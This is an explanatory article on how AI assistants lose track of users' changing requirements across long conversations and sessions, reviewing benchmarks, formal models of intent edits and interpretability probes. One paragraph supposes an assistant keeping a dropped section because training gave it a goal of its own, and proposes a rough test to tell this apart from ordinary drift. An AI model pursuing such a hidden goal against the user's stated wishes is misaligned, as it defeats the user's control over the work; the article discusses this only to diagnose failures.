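# Keeping track of user intent across long multi-session collaborations with AI

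## What it means to keep track of a user's intent

People now use AI systems for work that runs over days or weeks, such as a software project, a thesis chapter or a grant application, and what they want changes along the way. Keeping track of a user's intent means working out, at each step, what the person wants from the work now, given everything that has happened so far. This requires good memory, but memory isn't enough, because an assistant can have every past message in front of it and still build on a request the user has taken back.

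### How a language model takes in a conversation

These assistants run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. The model keeps nothing between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the default arrangement as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the whole conversation again for each new reply. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but only until five minutes after the last request. The earlier replies in the transcript don't have to come from the model. A developer can write them, and the model will continue from them. An assistant can seem to remember the morning's discussion because it reads the transcript again for each reply.

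A model's context window is the text it can read at once when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives its size as up to one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's recent models. That is enough for several novels, and a few weeks of conversation about a grant application would probably fit. But files, search results and the reply in progress also take up space, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. A requirement can therefore be stated explicitly in the window and still have no effect on the output.

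Many of these assistants are agents, meaning that the model can use tools to do things like open a file, edit it or run a command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the company's agent for programmers loops through gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, and can chain dozens of actions together. The user may not send any messages during this time, so an agent that starts from an outdated request can do a lot of work based on it before anyone checks.

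A session is one continuous conversation or agent run. When it ends, the software clears the model's working context, so the next session starts with an empty one. The user can sometimes reopen the old transcript and carry on. Otherwise, something else has to carry the information over, usually a memory feature, which stores information from past sessions and supplies some of it to later ones. Anthropic's Claude Code has two such mechanisms: a file of instructions that the user writes and notes that the model writes for itself. If a decision appears in neither and has left no trace in the project's files, the model starts the next session without it.

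Text can also be lost within a session. When a history grows too long for the context window, the software replaces the older part with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the model writes the summary. Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Anthropic's glossary for the product adds that instructions given only in conversation are most at risk. Users can't always check what was kept. OpenAI, whose GPT models have a similar feature, encrypts the compacted item and does not intend people to read it, so a user can't open it to see whether the page limit is still there.

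### A grant application in ten sessions

Intent is what the user currently wants from the collaboration, whether or not they have fully stated it. A requirement is a single condition the result must meet, such as a page limit or a programming language. A requirement is active if it still holds when the model acts.

For example, a user might write a grant application with an assistant over ten sessions. In session 1, the user asks for a budget of at most 2,000 euros, a section on a survey, a work plan that assigns some of the fieldwork to a partner organisation, and an account of every result from the pilot study. Four more things happen during the ten sessions.

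| Session | What the user says | What kind of change it is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The budget limit is now 3,000 euros | Replacement. The 2,000-euro limit becomes a superseded requirement |
| 5 | Drop the survey section | Withdrawal. The survey becomes a withdrawn requirement, with nothing in its place |
| 7 | Things have been hectic since the partner left | Implied change. The user mentions a fact and asks for nothing |
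| 9 | The whole application must fit on two pages | Addition, in conflict with the earlier demand to report every result |

One of the assistant's three jobs here is tracking, which means knowing which requirements are active. This is routine after session 5, when the 3,000-euro limit, the partner's fieldwork and the full results are active and the other two requests are not. Session 7 is harder because the user has given no instruction, yet the work plan still assigns fieldwork to an organisation that has gone. It is also unclear what should follow, since the user may want the fieldwork cut or may already have another partner in mind.

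Keeping track of intent also means reconciling requirements that conflict. The rule "the latest message wins" works for the budget, because the user plainly meant 3,000 to replace 2,000. It doesn't work for session 9, because a user who asks for two pages hasn't agreed to lose half the results and may not have noticed the conflict. A compact table might satisfy both requirements. If it can't, one has to be relaxed, and the user has a view on which. Models don't reliably handle such conflicts by default. Anthropic warns Claude Code's users that if two of their standing instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

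Finally, the assistant has to tell the user what it thinks has changed and what follows from that. It might note that the partner's departure leaves a gap in the work plan, or list the results that the two-page version leaves out. If the user can see a wrong guess, they can correct it in a sentence. Asking questions also burdens the user, and *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) includes that burden in a test of AI agents. Its user simulator (a program that plays the user) has limited patience. Every question uses up some of it, and a rejected proposal uses up more than a question does. Once the patience runs out, the agent has to act on what it knows.

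### Drift that nobody notices

The literature uses the word "drift" in two opposite ways. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that turn a conversation into database queries, uses "user intent drift" for cases where the user takes back or replaces an earlier request. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses "intent drift" for a failure of the model, in which superseded parts of the user's intent still influence its answer or actions. The second usage is better because it leaves a separate term, intent change, for what the user does, which is not an error. Intent drift is then the failure in which the model's work departs from what the user currently wants. For example, if the user raises a budget limit of 2,000 euros and the session 8 draft still plans for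 2,000, the model's work has drifted. This kind of drift, in which the model applies the right requirement with an earlier value, is called an old-value error.

Suppose the draft's costs come to 1,940 euros. The sums add up, and the total even respects the new limit. Nothing on the page tells the user that the assistant left out a second field trip for want of money that was there all along. This is silent intent drift: neither the model nor the output gives any sign of the departure, so the user has no cue to check. (Zhang, Chao and colleagues also write of "silent" shifts, but there the silence is the user's. A shift counts as silent in their test if the user doesn't announce it in full.)

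In *Everything the model forgets between sessions*, the software developer Leth (2026) describes banning a word from the interface of a food-journal app because it promised more certainty than the app could deliver. Leth replaced the word everywhere but didn't write the decision down. A few weeks later the word was back, in new text from a session that had no record of the ban. Such cases are hard to catch because the new text is reasonable in itself and shows no sign of a disagreement. "A model that argues with your decision is easy to deal with," Leth writes, since the user can see the argument and refuse. This is one developer's anecdote, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

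Leth's case began with lost information, but silent intent drift and forgetting can each occur without the other. An assistant can lose the partner's postal address and still know what the user wants. An assistant might also pass a quiz on the facts, answering "3,000 euros" when the user asks for the limit, and still produce a plan sized for 2,000 because it is extending an old draft that assumed the lower figure throughout.

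Completing a request is different from changing it. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) formally defines an intent as a function (the thing the user wants done) with a set of arguments (its details), and keeps a separate list of the arguments the user has revealed so far. In a reveal, the arguments stay the same and only the list grows. Someone who asks for a restaurant in New York and then mentions being vegan was vegan all along. In a revision, the value of an argument changes, say from New York to Brooklyn. In a switch, the function itself changes, as when the user goes from finding a restaurant to booking a table. So if the grant writer mentions in session 4 that the funder reads only English, a French draft from session 2 was never what the user wanted, though the assistant had no way of knowing. A budget drafted in session 2 under the 2,000-euro limit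 was correct when written and later went out of date.

In practice the two mix. Zhang, Chao and colleagues point out that when a user communicates only part of a change, the assistant again has an incomplete request. Over long periods, change is normal. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), on studying people's use of AI over time, observes that work on single conversations often assumes one definite goal, an assumption that fails when people come back over months with different tasks and circumstances.

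Intent drift also differs from an agent pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose an assistant kept the survey section because training had given it some objective that surveys serve. It would know that the user had dropped the section. One rough way to tell the cases apart is to give the assistant a correct list of the current requirements. The list should help if the assistant was following an outdated request, but change little if it was pursuing its own goal, because it already knew what the user wanted. The test is only rough because a correct list does not fully eliminate ordinary intent drift. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues supplied one alongside the old conversation, the model they tested improved but still did clearly worse than when it got the final task in a single message. An assistant that still fails with a correct list therefore doesn't necessarily have a hidden goal.

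### Intent as a set that the user edits

*When Users Change Their Minds* also offers a simple formal picture. At any moment t, the intent is a finite set of separate goals, Gₜ = {g₁, …, gₙ}, and the user changes it with three kinds of edit:

- Add(g): Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ ∪ {g}
- Delete(g): Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ ∖ {g}
- Replace(g, g′): Gₜ₊₁ = (Gₜ ∖ {g}) ∪ {g′}

The sign ∪ joins two sets, and ∖ removes the members of one set from another. Applying the edits in order gives the final set, G*, which a grader can use to judge the finished work.

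The grant application starts from

G₀ = {budget ≤ 2,000, survey section, partner's fieldwork, every result}.

Session 3 is Replace(budget ≤ 2,000, budget ≤ 3,000). Taking out the old limit leaves the survey, the fieldwork and the results; putting in the new one gives

G₁ = {budget ≤ 3,000, survey section, partner's fieldwork, every result}.

Session 5 is Delete(survey section):

G₂ = {budget ≤ 3,000, partner's fieldwork, every result}.

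Session 9 is Add(length ≤ 2 pages):

G₃ = {budget ≤ 3,000, partner's fieldwork, every result, length ≤ 2 pages}.

Small errors in tracking these edits have large effects. If the assistant treats session 3 as an Add, the set contains both budget limits. They don't conflict, since any budget under 2,000 euros meets both, so the assistant keeps working to the old limit and can produce the 1,940-euro draft. Order matters too. If the user deletes the survey and later adds it back, it is in the final set, but reversing those edits leaves it out. The assistant couldn't tell which result the user wanted from a summary that kept both requests but lost their order. Replace also depends on matching the new value to the right old one ("make it 3,000" could refer to euros or to words). Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that putting the new value in the wrong field was a common failure in tasks where models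 had to fill in the fields of a software command.

The worked example also shows two gaps. Session 7 produced no edit, so the partner's fieldwork stays in G₃ until somebody infers a Delete or a Replace from a passing remark. Adding the page limit raised no error, although perhaps no document can satisfy the resulting set. Liu and colleagues count a change as a revision only if it removes at least one earlier commitment from the set, which excludes pure additions. By that test the user revised nothing in session 9, even though that session gives the assistant the most trouble.

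Other things don't fit into the set at all. Zhang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their representation suits tasks that break down into separate, checkable goals. It is hard to say when a draft has met a request like "Make it sound confident, but not boastful." The set also has no ranking, so G₃ doesn't show whether the page limit outweighs the full results. A funder's rule probably does outweigh a preference, but that judgment comes from knowing about funders, not from the set. The set also doesn't record what depends on each item. The 2,000-euro limit may have led the assistant to plan for one field trip, and deleting the limit doesn't delete that plan. Zhang, Cao and colleagues note that such leftover conclusions can survive in a summary because they look consistent with everything around them.

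The set of requirements also omits the reasons for changing it. If the user dropped the survey because it cost too much, they might reinstate it when the budget rises, but if the ethics board refused it, more money would change nothing. The set is the same in both cases. Leth makes a similar complaint about code, which preserves what the developer chose but not the rejected options or the reasons for rejecting them. The set also can't show that a requirement has been postponed, because each one is either in or out. Leth found that after a couple of weeks, a task put off on purpose looks exactly like one that everyone forgot.

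## Requirements revealed, revised and withdrawn in conversation

Several research groups have measured how well models follow a user's intent within a single conversation, where the model doesn't have to remember anything between sessions. Most of them give a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once spread over many messages, and score both answers with the same grader. The difference between the scores is how much worse the model does when the task is spread over a conversation.

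### A request that arrives in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran a simple version of this comparison, in which the user reveals a fixed request bit by bit. One of their tasks is a school maths problem. Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so how long will it take to have 60? In the split version, the user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then adds one fact per message: the fight is with Jay's sister, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, the target is 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. After four messages, the obvious answer is three hours. The fifth changes the answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only twelve. A model that has already answered "three hours" has to redo the sum.

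The experiment covered 600 such requests in six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and summaries of long documents. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, played the user. All 15 models did worse on every task they attempted when the request came in pieces, with an average relative loss of 39%. Rewording explains little of this loss, since the models kept 95.1% of their original score when they got the same pieces as a bulleted list in one message. The scoring also favored the split version, because a conversation counted as a success as soon as the model gave one correct answer.

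Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into lower ability and lower reliability. They ran each request N = 10 times per condition, scored each run from 0 to 100, and computed three figures from the scores S₁, …, S_N:

- Average performance: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. When the same request was given in pieces, a model's good and bad runs were about 50 points apart. So the models could often still do the task, but they did it much less consistently.

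This division is coarser than it looks because four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so each run scores either 0 or 100. A model that solves a problem in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that solves it in only two, even though their averages are 80 and 20. So some of the measured unreliability is simply a lower chance of success.

Turning down the randomness in the model's output didn't fix the problem. At the lowest setting for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with 3 for complete requests. In a smaller test with two models, splitting a request across two messages was enough to cause the effect. The exception was translation, where the models did about as well when the user supplied a document two sentences at a time as when they had it all at once. Laban and Hayashi's explanation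 is that each sentence can be translated on its own, whereas the last fact about the snowballs changes the whole answer.

The strongest models in that experiment were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old. Laban's team later repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10 to 20% on the Python tasks.

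In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), Handa and Azad used the same method for factual questions that take several steps to answer. After each message, software searched a collection of documents and passed the results to the model. The average loss was 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said so far and 16.3% when it used only the latest message, which often makes little sense alone. Unreliability rose by 47%. The ten models tested include the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, but eight are fairly small open models, so the average is weak evidence about the strongest systems. Training can also reduce the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), it raised one small model's accuracy on split requests from 44.7% to 71.7%.

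### Adding changes of mind

In all these experiments, the user wants the same thing from start to finish. Tack and colleagues, whose definition of intent appears in the previous section, let the user's wishes change as well. In slightly shortened notation, they write the intent at turn t as

Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Rₜ, yₜ),

where fₜ is the function, Cₜ is the set of its arguments, Rₜ is the part of Cₜ that the user has revealed, and yₜ is the correct answer. In this notation, the three kinds of change look like this:

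- Reveal: fₜ = fₜ₋₁, Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ and Rₜ₋₁ ⊆ Rₜ.
- Revision: fₜ = fₜ₋₁ and |Rₜ| = |Rₜ₋₁|, but at least one revealed argument has a new value.
- Switch: fₜ ≠ fₜ₋₁. Any arguments the two tasks share keep their values.

A revision keeps the number of revealed arguments the same, and the scheme doesn't include withdrawal. The grant writer could therefore raise the budget limit from 2,000 to 3,000 euros, but couldn't drop the survey section while leaving everything else unchanged.

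A conversation full of changes is laborious to grade, because someone has to work out the right answer to a request that exists nowhere else. Tack and colleagues avoid this by starting with a test question whose answer is known and building the conversation backwards from it. For the snowball problem, a language model would extract the function (find how long Jay needs) and the arguments (20 an hour, 60 in total and so on). It would then invent a wrong value for one argument, say 30 an hour, which the user will state early and correct later. It would also invent an earlier task that shares some details, such as working out how many snowballs Jay has after two hours, so that the user has something to switch away from.

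A scheduler then orders these events so that the wrong value comes before its correction and the user specifies a task in full before leaving it. By the last turn, the user's intent exactly matches the original problem, so the original grader can mark the final answer. The pipeline also discards cases where details invented for the earlier task would change the answer to the final task.

The user's messages contain only what is new. Most come from templates and open with a cue such as "Wait, I need to correct that", so the model doesn't have to notice unannounced changes. This makes the task an easy version of the problem.

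Each conversation in the main experiment had seven user messages, including two reveals, two revisions and two switches. The tasks were 200 grade-school maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 research questions that required searching documents, and 50 repairs to real software projects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for the complete request in one message and then for the changing conversation.

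| Model | Maths | Database queries | Research questions | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
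| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The maths column is the most striking because the models almost never fail these problems when given them in full. Every model lost between 16 and 22 points, and the newest GPT model lost slightly more than its two predecessors.

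The scores in the software column have more to do with how agents use their tool calls than with how well they track intent. An agent that never submits a repair scores zero however well it understood the user, and Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, ran out of calls and timed out. These agents used nearly all their calls to read and search files, and fewer than 4 in 100 to run or edit code. The limit was usually 100 calls per turn, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 got 200. DeepSeek lost nothing on these tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost two points, which is one repair out of 50.

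Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. Revisions did little damage. With two revisions and no other changes, GPT 5.5 scored 97.0% on maths (against 99.0% for the complete request), 77% on database queries (against 80%) and 61% on research questions (against 65%). Its score on software repairs rose from 86% to 90%. Two switches did more harm on maths (87.5%) and database queries (65%). On research questions, however, two switches lowered the score only from 65% to 62%, while two reveals lowered it to 46%. That result doesn't fit Tack and colleagues' claim that the switch is consistently the hardest change.

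They also had GPT 5.1 state the user's current intent at the end of each turn of the maths conversations. It was right 96% of the time with two revisions and 82% with two switches. So a recent model usually registers a correction that the user clearly announces. It has more trouble working out which details from an old task still apply to a new one, especially if the user reveals or revises something after the switch.

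To test whether length alone makes conversations harder, Tack and colleagues took four-turn maths conversations and added three turns that only repeated earlier content. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on the originals and 87.5% on the longer versions. When the added turns contained more changes by the user instead of repeats, it scored 82.0%. The changes therefore seem to matter more than the number of turns, at least at this length. Extra reasoning before each answer didn't help. On the maths conversations with changes, GPT 5.1 scored 82% with extra reasoning and 83% without it.

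### Replaced values and withdrawn requirements

IntentFlux, the benchmark that Zhang, Cao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, focuses on values and requirements the user has abandoned. It also starts from existing tasks and keeps their graders, but adds two kinds of outdated material to the conversation. A variant is a plausible value that the user later replaces, like the 2,000-euro limit. A decoy is a plausible requirement that the user later withdraws, like the survey section. IntentFlux includes a decoy only if following it would change the grader's result, so a model that still follows it can't pass by accident.

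The conversations have three levels, which allow at most one, three or five variants per goal and the same maximum number of decoys. Changes to different goals are interleaved, so the user may alter one requirement, move on to another and then return to the first. After the last change, the simulated user asks for the final answer without summarizing the current requirements.

In a first run on 627 tasks with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average score fell from 0.476 at the easy level to 0.384 at the hard level. The conversations also grew from about 13 turns to 37, so it isn't yet clear that outdated requirements caused the drop.

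The main comparison uses 125 tasks and eight models. Each task has a score between 0 and 1, and a model gets credit only for a perfect score. If cᵢ is 1 when the model gets full credit on task i and 0 otherwise, then

gap = (average cᵢ when the final request comes in one message) − (average cᵢ when the model must recover it from the conversation).

The table gives the share of tasks with full credit as a percentage, and the gap in percentage points.

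| Model | One message | Easy | Medium | Hard | Gap at the hard level (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 40.8 (30.4 to 51.2) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 20.0 | 38.4 (29.6 to 47.2) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 26.4 | 36.8 (28.0 to 45.6) |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 23.2 | 34.4 (26.4 to 43.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 22.4 | 38.4 (30.4 to 47.2) |
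| HY3 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 39.2 (30.4 to 48.0) |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 44.8 (36.0 to 53.6) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 23.2 | 36.0 (28.0 to 44.8) |

Every interval is well above zero, and the same holds at the easy and medium levels. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models by the size of their gap.

The marking rule explains most of why models this strong score only about 60% on a complete request. Of the 125 tasks, 42 ask for a table caption or a summary, where a perfect score is almost impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash never achieved one on these tasks in either condition. On the other 83 tasks, it succeeded 79 times (95%) with the request in one message and 33 times (40%) in the hard conversations.

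This is far worse than the two or three points GPT 5.5 usually loses to revisions. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, so it's hard to say which difference matters. Tack and colleagues' revision test had two corrections in three turns, each with an explicit cue. IntentFlux has more changes in longer conversations, and it includes withdrawals. Gemini lost about 25 points even on its easy level. From these results, I think models handle a couple of clear corrections well and do worse as replaced and withdrawn material accumulates, but nobody has varied the number of changes, the kind of change and the wording separately.

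A minority of the failures may come from the test itself. In an audit, Zhang, Cao and colleagues recovered the intended final request for 95% of the 125 tasks. The other 5% may not have had a clear right answer, but they are too few to explain gaps of 34 points or more.

### What the equal-length control rules out

Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested whether conversation length alone could explain the loss by building a control with the same number of turns but no changes. The user states the complete final request in the first message and spends the remaining turns confirming that nothing has changed. The control's messages total about 13,200 characters on average, against 14,600 in the conversations with changes. Qwen3.5-122B's average score, counting partial credit, was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for the long conversation without changes and 0.469 for the conversation with changes.

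Adding turns lowered the score by 0.044, and the score was a further 0.265 lower in the conversation with changes, so the number of turns can't be the main cause. As Zhang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge, the control doesn't separate the effects of replacing a value, withdrawing a requirement, and the order and wording of the messages.

The control gives the model the full request at the start, while in the changing conversations the user adds some goals along the way. Part of the 0.265 could therefore come from getting the request in pieces, which Laban and Hayashi had already found to lower performance even when users didn't change their minds. Separating this effect from the effect of revisions would take another control that reveals the final requirements gradually over the same number of turns and never revises them.

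The maths tasks are an exception to the overall result. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.952 on these 21 problems in a single message, and 0.667 in both the control and the conversation with changes. Turns that changed nothing therefore accounted for the whole drop. Zhang, Cao and colleagues attribute this to the model committing to an answer too early. Repeated turns did not lower the score in Tack and colleagues' maths test, but that test used a different model, GPT 5.1, and much shorter conversations.

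The control covers only one model, and the exact size of its drop is uncertain because the study gives two averages for that model on the medium-level conversations for the same 125 tasks, 0.469 and, elsewhere, 0.367. The control's 0.734 is far above both, so the direction of the result is the same with either figure.

Tool-use tasks, in which the model has to call a software function with the right values, behaved differently from the rest. As outdated material increased in the 627-task run, the average score on them rose slightly, from 0.657 at the easy level to 0.705 at the hard level, while scores on the two sets of programming tasks fell sharply. But on the 125-task test, Qwen3.5-122B still scored lower on tool-use tasks in changing conversations (0.667) than on complete requests (0.952). Once the user has started changing things, more changes don't seem to make these tasks harder, for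 reasons that aren't known.

### Restating the request

All three groups tried restating the whole request as a remedy for models losing track of it. Laban and Hayashi tested GPT-4o on four of their tasks, where it averaged 93.0 when requests were complete and 59.1 when they came in pieces. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised the score to 65.3. A single recap at the end raised it to 76.6, but real users don't know in advance which message will be the last.

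Tack and colleagues tried two kinds of reminder with GPT 5.5 on the database queries. In one, the user tells the model to list all the conditions that apply before it answers. In the other, the simulator supplies the correct list. For example, after the user says, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count," the simulator adds that the question is about customers with accounts, that they should be female and born before 1950, and that the district is Sokolov. Both reminders helped. With two switches, the correct list raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% the model reached when the request came in one message. Accuracy with the correct list also stayed below the one-message level for every other mix of changes. Because the list tells the model what the user wants, some of the loss must come from acting on a correct request while the old conversation is still in its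 context.

When Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the correct list of current requirements (see the previous section), its score at the medium level rose from 0.367 to 0.549, compared with 0.778 when it worked from a single message. With StateForge, a tracker that must infer the current requirements from the conversation, the model scored 0.467.

Restating the request had a much larger effect in one experiment. Zhang, Cao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-122B as an agent in 100 simulated service tasks, such as deliveries and travel bookings. It averaged 0.697 when the user's request never changed and 0.594 when the request changed and the user gave no summary at the end, a difference of 0.103 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.180). When the user made the same changes but restated the complete final request in the closing turns, the average was 0.720, no longer below the average for unchanged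 requests.

This gap concerns partial credit only, as the agent completed just 19% of the tasks perfectly in each of the three conditions. Still, it should warn test designers that a simulated user who sums up the requirements at the end can hide a model's failure to keep track of them.

Given this finding, Laban and Hayashi suggest that users ask the model to consolidate everything said so far and take the result into a new conversation, which also leaves the old text behind. If users have changed their minds along the way, the consolidated version may still contain a superseded or withdrawn requirement. They need to read it before using it, because an outdated 2,000-euro limit is easier to spot in a short list than in a finished budget.

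### How long models keep up

The tests described so far grade one final answer, but in a long collaboration the user needs good work at every step and will tolerate only so many bad responses. The EvolIF benchmark, introduced by Jia, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *One Battle After Another*, therefore lets each conversation run until the simulated user loses patience.

Each conversation involves one or more writing topics, and each topic has its own set of requirements, such as words to avoid or a particular tone. At every turn, the user can continue with the current topic, start a new one or return to an old one, and can add, modify or remove requirements. Jia and colleagues sort the requirements into 12 groups of mutually exclusive options and allow at most one from each group per topic, so the active requirements can't contradict each other in that way. The user starts with three units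 of patience. A reply that misses any active requirement costs one unit, and a fully correct reply restores all three, so the conversation ends after three failures in a row. (The printed formula has the two cases the wrong way round, but the description is clear.)

GPT-5 did best of the ten models. Its conversations lasted 19.3 turns on average, compared with 16.4 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 7.9 for Mistral Large 3, which came last. GPT-5 met every active requirement in an average of 14.1 turns per conversation, and its longest run without a mistake averaged 8.8 turns. On average, 66.4% of its turns in a conversation were fully correct. It met 88.6% of individual requirements, so it typically failed by missing one or two while following the rest, which a user can easily overlook.

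Jia and colleagues emphasise that the models are bad at recovering from mistakes. After a failed turn, even GPT-5 got the next one right only 29% of the time. However, the stopping rule lowers this figure. Every conversation that ends for lack of patience ends with three failures in a row, and the first two count as failed recoveries. A model that makes one mistake, recovers at once, does well for ten turns and then fails three times has a recovery rate of one in three. The same rule limits the share of correct turns, since a 20-turn conversation that ends this way can't score above 85%.

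EvolIF also has no version in which the user gives the same requirements in one message, so it can't show how much of the trouble comes from the changes. The hardest requirements involved planning at the level of words and characters, which models may well get wrong in a single request too. The benchmark does show how quickly a session becomes frustrating. Half of the conversations with the best models were over by about turn 15, and half of those with most of the other models were over by about turn 10.

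GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and comparable results for newer models are scarce. The benchmark *ToolTurns* (November 2026) includes Claude Opus 4.8, which is more recent than any Claude model in the tests above. Opus handled 74.7% of opening requests correctly and 68.6% of second follow-up requests, which depend on the conversation so far. The 6.1-point gap may reflect a difference in difficulty, since the opening and follow-up requests are different tasks. The language model that judged the answers also didn't have the tool results from earlier in the conversation, so it may have marked answers wrong when Opus correctly reused something it had already looked up.

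## Why a model returns to a requirement the user has replaced

When a user raises a budget limit from 2,000 to 3,000 euros, the old figure stays in the transcript, and the model has to use the new one instead. To study how this goes wrong, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, counted which wrong answers models give, then looked inside small models as they gave them. They attribute the errors to the model drawing its answer from an older value even though it still holds the current one. Other experiments suggest that models also make this mistake because they rely on their own earlier answers.

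### How attention works

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and updates these lists through a stack of layers. Attention is the step in which one position takes in information from earlier positions. At the position where the answer will begin, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a list called a key at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the higher that position scores. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then takes in information from each position in proportion to its weight. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

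A question about the budget limit matches both "the limit is 2,000 euros" and "the limit is now 3,000 euros" well, so the model needs to have learned to prefer the later statement.

### Old values compete with the current one

In the simplest experiment, the prompt sets a variable to a number, changes it several times and asks for the latest value, with unrelated lines as padding. With two old values, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was right on 91% of 20-line prompts and 70% of 80-line prompts. With eight old values, it was right on 51% and 38%. When the variable never changed, the model was nearly perfect at the same lengths, so length does little harm alone but makes updates harder to follow. In 331 of its 333 failures, the model returned an old value of the right variable. In the other two, it copied a different number from the text.

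When the model gave an old value, it was often the one most recently replaced. With eight old values, that one accounted for 44% of these errors, compared with the 12.5% expected if the model had picked among them at random.

Larger models can handle more revisions. GPT-4o and two open models with 70 billion or more parameters still gave old values when a 320-line prompt contained 64 of them, though they correctly answered every prompt of that length that had no updates. In a harder test with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could reason briefly first.

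Multiple-choice tests can hide this kind of error even when they get the overall error rate about right. On ICF-Bench questions about changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.3% when it wrote its own answers and 70.9% when it chose from a list. Old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors when it wrote its own answers, but only 29.4% when it chose from a list. GPT-4o classified most of the free-form answers, so the 82.1% figure is approximate, but the gap is too wide for a few wrong labels to explain.

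Guo and colleagues built a benchmark called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM). Its core is 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about music, meals and ways of learning, then asks for the current value of one. When the user mentioned the old value again near the question, Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value in 75.5 to 94.5% of dialogues, depending on how close the other preferences were.

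That test was somewhat unfair, because the user said they were "still thinking about" the old value, which a person might take as a change of mind. When the user instead described it as an earlier choice that was no longer current, Qwen's rate of old-value errors fell from 84.8% to 25.5%, so the wording caused most of the effect. The mention's position also had an effect. In 600 pairs of dialogues with the same clearly outdated mention, moving it closer to the question raised the rate from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o made no old-value errors in either position.

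Qwen's accuracy on the original dialogues fell from 12.3% to 7.3% when the question included a warning that later mentions of earlier choices weren't updates. Guo and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made the earlier choices more prominent, but they didn't test this separately.

### The current value is still readable

A wrong answer could mean that the model had lost the current value. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the model's internal numbers. This probe predicted which of 21 preferences was current from the last layer's numbers at the answer position, in dialogues outside its training data. When the model gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels gave 3.2 to 6.4%, about the rate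 expected from guessing among 21 options.

After adjusting for length, the probabilities were about seven points lower on old-value errors than on correct answers, so the information had weakened a little. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

The next measurement was where attention went. If A_old and A_current are the total weights on the old and current values, the old values' share is

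ρ = A_old / (A_old + A_current).

In Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher on old-value errors than on correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 1.2 points (interval −0.5 to 2.8), so there is no clear evidence that the same shift accounts for Llama's errors.

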